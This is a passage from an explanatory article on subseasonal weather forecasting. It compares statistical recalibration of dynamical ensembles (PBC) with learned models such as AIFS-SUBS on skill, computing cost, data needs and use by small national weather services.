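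### Can only a better model add new signal?

The case for investing in models is that correction can improve forecasts only so far. Once the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies, any further gain requires more information about the coming weeks, which recalibration can't add. Guan and colleagues accept this, describing PBC as a tool for post-processing "rather than a replacement for input model improvement".

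Dong and Mengaldo's S2S-JEPA suggests that some of that information is still available. Most learned models have to reproduce the weather in every grid cell, including details that nobody can predict weeks ahead. S2S-JEPA works differently:

- An encoder compresses a week of daily data on 79 atmospheric, ocean and land variables into an abstract description.
- A second network predicts the description of the following week, and repeats this up to week six.
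- Training compares each prediction with the encoder's description of the week that really followed, so the model can ignore unpredictable detail.
- Separate networks turn the predicted descriptions into temperature, rain and pressure.

The researchers tested it on 102 start dates between December 2023 and November 2025. For temperature over land, its average correlation with the real weather in week three was 0.29, compared with 0.35 for ECMWF's ensemble average. It led by a statistically significant margin in weeks five and six, with 0.23 against 0.18 in week six. For rain, ECMWF's model had the higher correlation from week three to week six.

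Simple rescaling wouldn't close the temperature gap, but a seasonal correction might close part of it. The study seems to measure both models' departures from ERA5's climatology, so any ECMWF bias that changes with the season would lower ECMWF's correlation. The test was also short, at two years. AIFS-SUBS's forecasts of tropical storm activity stay skillful for longer, which is another sign that a new model can capture signal that the dynamical model loses.

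However, lagged observations add information without any simulation, and a network such as ResU-Net can extract signal from parts of a forecast that the model uses poorly. A perfect model would already contain all of this information, because it starts from today's atmosphere, ocean and land, but real models lose some of it as the forecast runs.

A better model may also need correction before its advantage shows. Suppose an improved version of the model in the earlier example still gives probabilities of 50% and 5%, but the event now occurs in 32% and 14% of those cases. The signal is twice as strong and resolution is four times as high, yet the skill is −0.06, below the recalibrated old model's +0.01. Recalibrating the new model in the same way would raise its skill to +0.045.

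## What does each approach need to run as a forecasting service?

PBC needs little computing power, but it needs a new ensemble from another model for every forecast and about 20 years of that model's hindcasts for training. AIFS-SUBS makes its own forecasts and hindcasts with a small fraction of the energy a dynamical model uses, though it still needs an estimate of the current weather to start from.

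### Who pays for the forecast that PBC corrects?

Teams in the AI Weather Quest reported their staff and computers on forms that ECMWF publishes.

| Entry | Method | People | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StillLearning | PBC on ECMWF's dynamical model | 6–10 | 8–48 | Fewer than 4 |
| Huracan | PoET on ECMWF's dynamical model | 1–5 | 48–1,000 | 64–256 |
| AIFSgaia | AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 | 11–20 | 48–1,000 | 16–64 |

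The hardware figures are maximums for development or forecasting, so the daily forecast may need much less.

The table also leaves out the supercomputer that runs ECMWF's dynamical model, which StillLearning and Huracan both depend on. In a 30-day month, ECMWF makes 3,030 forecast runs (101 members a day) and 3,300 hindcast runs (11 members for each of 20 past years, on 15 dates), so more than half of the runs are used to measure the model's habitual errors. ECMWF already needs those hindcasts for operational debiasing, so PBC adds very little computing. A service that had to produce the same inputs itself would need a supercomputer.

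PoET's developers called data handling their biggest challenge, because the global files run to terabytes even on a 1.5-degree grid.

### Late data and weekend work

MicroEnsemble's weekend submissions depended on another centre's forecasts, which reached the team only after a delay. Scheduled downloads also failed at times, apparently because the files came out late. The faulty input data in spring was another problem of relying on an outside source.

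ECMWF reviewed the teams' answers in August 2026 and found no other team that mentioned weekend work. But the form covered problems in developing a model, so other teams may have had similar trouble without reporting it.

A centre that corrects its own forecasts could run PBC as soon as its ensemble is finished. For anyone else, a delay reduces the warning time. If a forecast for day 19 arrives two days late, users have 17 days to prepare.

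PBC takes so little computing to train that a service could also keep a second version for another centre's model as a backup. ECMWF offers free subseasonal data from several centres, including those in Montreal, Washington and Tokyo. The backup would be safer if it drew its data from a different supplier, such as the archives at the International Research Institute or the China Meteorological Administration, which ECMWF also lists.

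### How much cheaper is AIFS-SUBS to run?

According to ECMWF, a 46-day run of AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy than one of the dynamical model and finishes roughly 920 times faster. But the dynamical model calculates about 80 times as many values for each upper-air variable, because its grid has about ten times as many points and it has 137 vertical levels instead of 18.

Much of the saving in computing thus comes from describing the atmosphere in less detail. A dynamical model with a grid this coarse would also need far less computing, but it would probably be less accurate. For weekly averages in weeks three and four, AIFS-SUBS has roughly the same skill as the full dynamical model while using less computing.

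A centre could use the energy saved by an AI model to run a larger ensemble. One 101-member dynamical forecast uses as much energy as about 20,000 runs of AIFS-SUBS. But most of the benefit comes from the first 100 or so members. If the members are independent draws from the correct odds, going from 100 to 1,000 raises RPSS by just under 0.01. The extra members matter more for rare events. For a 5% risk, they reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.7.

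Hindcasts that use little energy may be more valuable than a huge ensemble. Running ten members from every calendar date in each of 20 past years takes 73,000 runs. Together, these use as much energy as 365 runs of the dynamical model, or less than four days of ECMWF's regular forecasts. The centre could keep using these hindcasts until it changed the model, adding one new year at a time.

Training is also practical, at least for a large centre. The main stage took about four days on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, not counting the final tuning or the experiments that led to the design. A service that downloads the finished model does not need to do any of this work.

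### What does AIFS-SUBS still need from physics-based models?

ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS mostly on ERA5, which it made with an older version of its dynamical model. Each AIFS-SUBS forecast also starts from an analysis, which ECMWF makes partly from short runs of the dynamical model. A centre could replace its 46-day dynamical runs with AIFS-SUBS, but it would still need either a dynamical model for those short runs or an analysis from a centre that runs one. ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence through its AI-DOP project, but has published scores only up to day ten.

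ERA5 and ECMWF's current operational analyses come from different model versions and treat the ocean surface differently. A model trained on one may do worse when it starts from the other, so ECMWF included recent operational analyses in the final training of AIFS-SUBS.

Both approaches will also have to deal with a new reanalysis. ECMWF expects to publish the first part of ERA6, the successor to ERA5, towards the end of 2027, covering 2007 onwards (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Refitting PBC would be quick and retraining AIFS-SUBS would take days, but neither could rely on the first part alone. This is because AIFS-SUBS trains on data from 1979, while PBC learns from 20 years of hindcasts and needs data from the 20 years before the earliest of them to set its quintile thresholds.

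### ECMWF's experimental forecasts

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced that it had started running AIFS-SUBS in real time, with forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It describes the service as experimental and the model as a first version. Anyone can view the charts on ECMWF's website or download the model's weights.

ECMWF warns that week-four forecasts in general are highly uncertain. Forecasts for weeks five and six must be even more so, and in earlier tests AIFS-SUBS was also worse than the dynamical model at predicting tropical temperature in those weeks. Anyone who already relies on the dynamical ensemble would be wise to keep using it for now and compare it with the new charts.

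### Odds or full weather maps?

PBC's published forecasts give probabilities for temperature, rain and pressure. The method can also handle other variables and ranges narrower than quintiles, as it did in the tests on extreme weeks. But each new product needs its own history of forecasts and observations.

AIFS-SUBS produces complete weather maps. It predicts temperature and wind at 18 levels, and humidity at most of them. Near the surface it also predicts wind, cloud, rain, snowfall and sunlight. Users can therefore calculate the odds of combinations of events that the developers never considered.

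Winn cites the Texas winter storms of February 2021 as a case where a longer warning could have helped. At least 246 people died in the disruption. With more notice, officials might have trucked in extra natural gas. PBC can supply the odds of extreme cold, which would be enough for that decision. But the operator of a grid with many wind farms would also want to know the chance of severe cold and weak wind in the same week. AIFS-SUBS can estimate that directly, because each ensemble member contains both temperature and wind.

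However, the model's probabilities tend to be overconfident. Its maps show only one moment per day, so it can't give the daily maximum temperatures that a heat warning might need.

### Could small weather services use them?

Guan and colleagues present PBC as a low-cost option for weather services with few resources. They point to the 2018 floods in Kenya, which seasonal forecasts missed but subseasonal rain forecasts clearly warned of while there was still time to prepare.

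A national service could correct only its own area, since PBC treats each grid cell separately. Kenya covers an area of about 20 cells. At 20 coefficients per cell, Persistence++ would need to fit about 400 numbers for each variable and lead time, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The Quest entry LPM would be even simpler.

The service could also train PBC on records from its own rain gauges, because the method works with any record of past weather. This would avoid copying ERA5's rainfall errors, but the gauge record would have to be long and fairly complete. The grid cells are too large to distinguish a wet hillside from a dry valley nearby.

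The easiest option is to download finished Quest entries. ECMWF's faster release of these forecasts is meant partly for institutions outside the competition. ECMWF's *README AI Weather Quest* describes past entries as provided "as-is", so a service that relied on them would have no guarantee of quality.

Running AIFS-SUBS locally is harder but feasible. ECMWF's *aifs ens 1.0*, the download page for its medium-range AI ensemble, explains how to run that model on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, though more slowly. AIFS-SUBS has a much coarser grid, so it should need less memory. But it requires starting data from higher in the stratosphere, and the service would need hindcasts as well as the forecast to correct the model's biases.

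ECMWF can't supply computing power to Quest teams and suggests they apply to computing centres, where demand is high. The Quest's advisory board discussed limited computing capacity as a possible obstacle when it considered how to involve more national services and African institutions. Some smaller services forecast only for their own area, and some don't make subseasonal forecasts at all, so the regional scores ECMWF is adding may interest them more than a global ranking.

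A learned model is not enough by itself. The Kenyan team Fahamu has one, but its rain forecasts are very poor. Because rain matters so much to farming in the region, correcting that error would probably help more than a larger ensemble.

### Has any forecast centre adopted PBC?

No forecast centre appears to have adopted PBC as of early December 2026, less than two months after *Nature* published the paper. Even ECMWF, where two of the paper's co-authors work, uses the standard comparison with the model's own hindcasts in its new AIFS-SUBS charts.

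Guan and colleagues note that Belgium's Royal Meteorological Institute already uses a statistical correction in daily operations to adjust each ensemble member. They describe PBC as a "drop-in replacement" for standard debiasing, but a cautious centre would probably run both for a while. Both can use the same model runs, so the centre could return to the debiased forecast if PBC received faulty data. The centre would also have to keep issuing the original ensemble for users who need maps or scenarios.

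### Using a learned model and PBC together

A service can run AIFS-SUBS for the forecasts and hindcasts, then use PBC to correct the forecast probabilities. Guan and colleagues did this for 2025 and doubled the model's skill. For each start date, they needed 100 forecast runs and 200 hindcast runs. By ECMWF's estimate, these 300 runs together use about as much energy as one and a half runs of the dynamical model.

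With such low energy use, the hindcasts in that test could also have 100 members, like the forecasts, instead of ten. That would take 2,000 runs per start date, which together would use as much energy as ten dynamical runs.

However, Guan and colleagues corrected a model trained only on ERA5, while the version ECMWF now runs in real time was also trained on operational analyses. PBC would need new hindcasts from the live version, and its gain might be different. Those hindcasts would also be hard to match to the live forecasts. If they started from ERA5, PBC would learn the errors of forecasts that start from a different kind of data than the live ones. If they started from old operational analyses, the quality of that data would vary over the 20 years because ECMWF upgraded its system during that time.

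A service could avoid most of this problem by using AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, which starts its live forecasts from the preliminary version of ERA5, as ECMWF did in the Quest. Its hindcasts could start from ERA5 itself, so PBC would train on forecasts made in nearly the same way as those it corrects.
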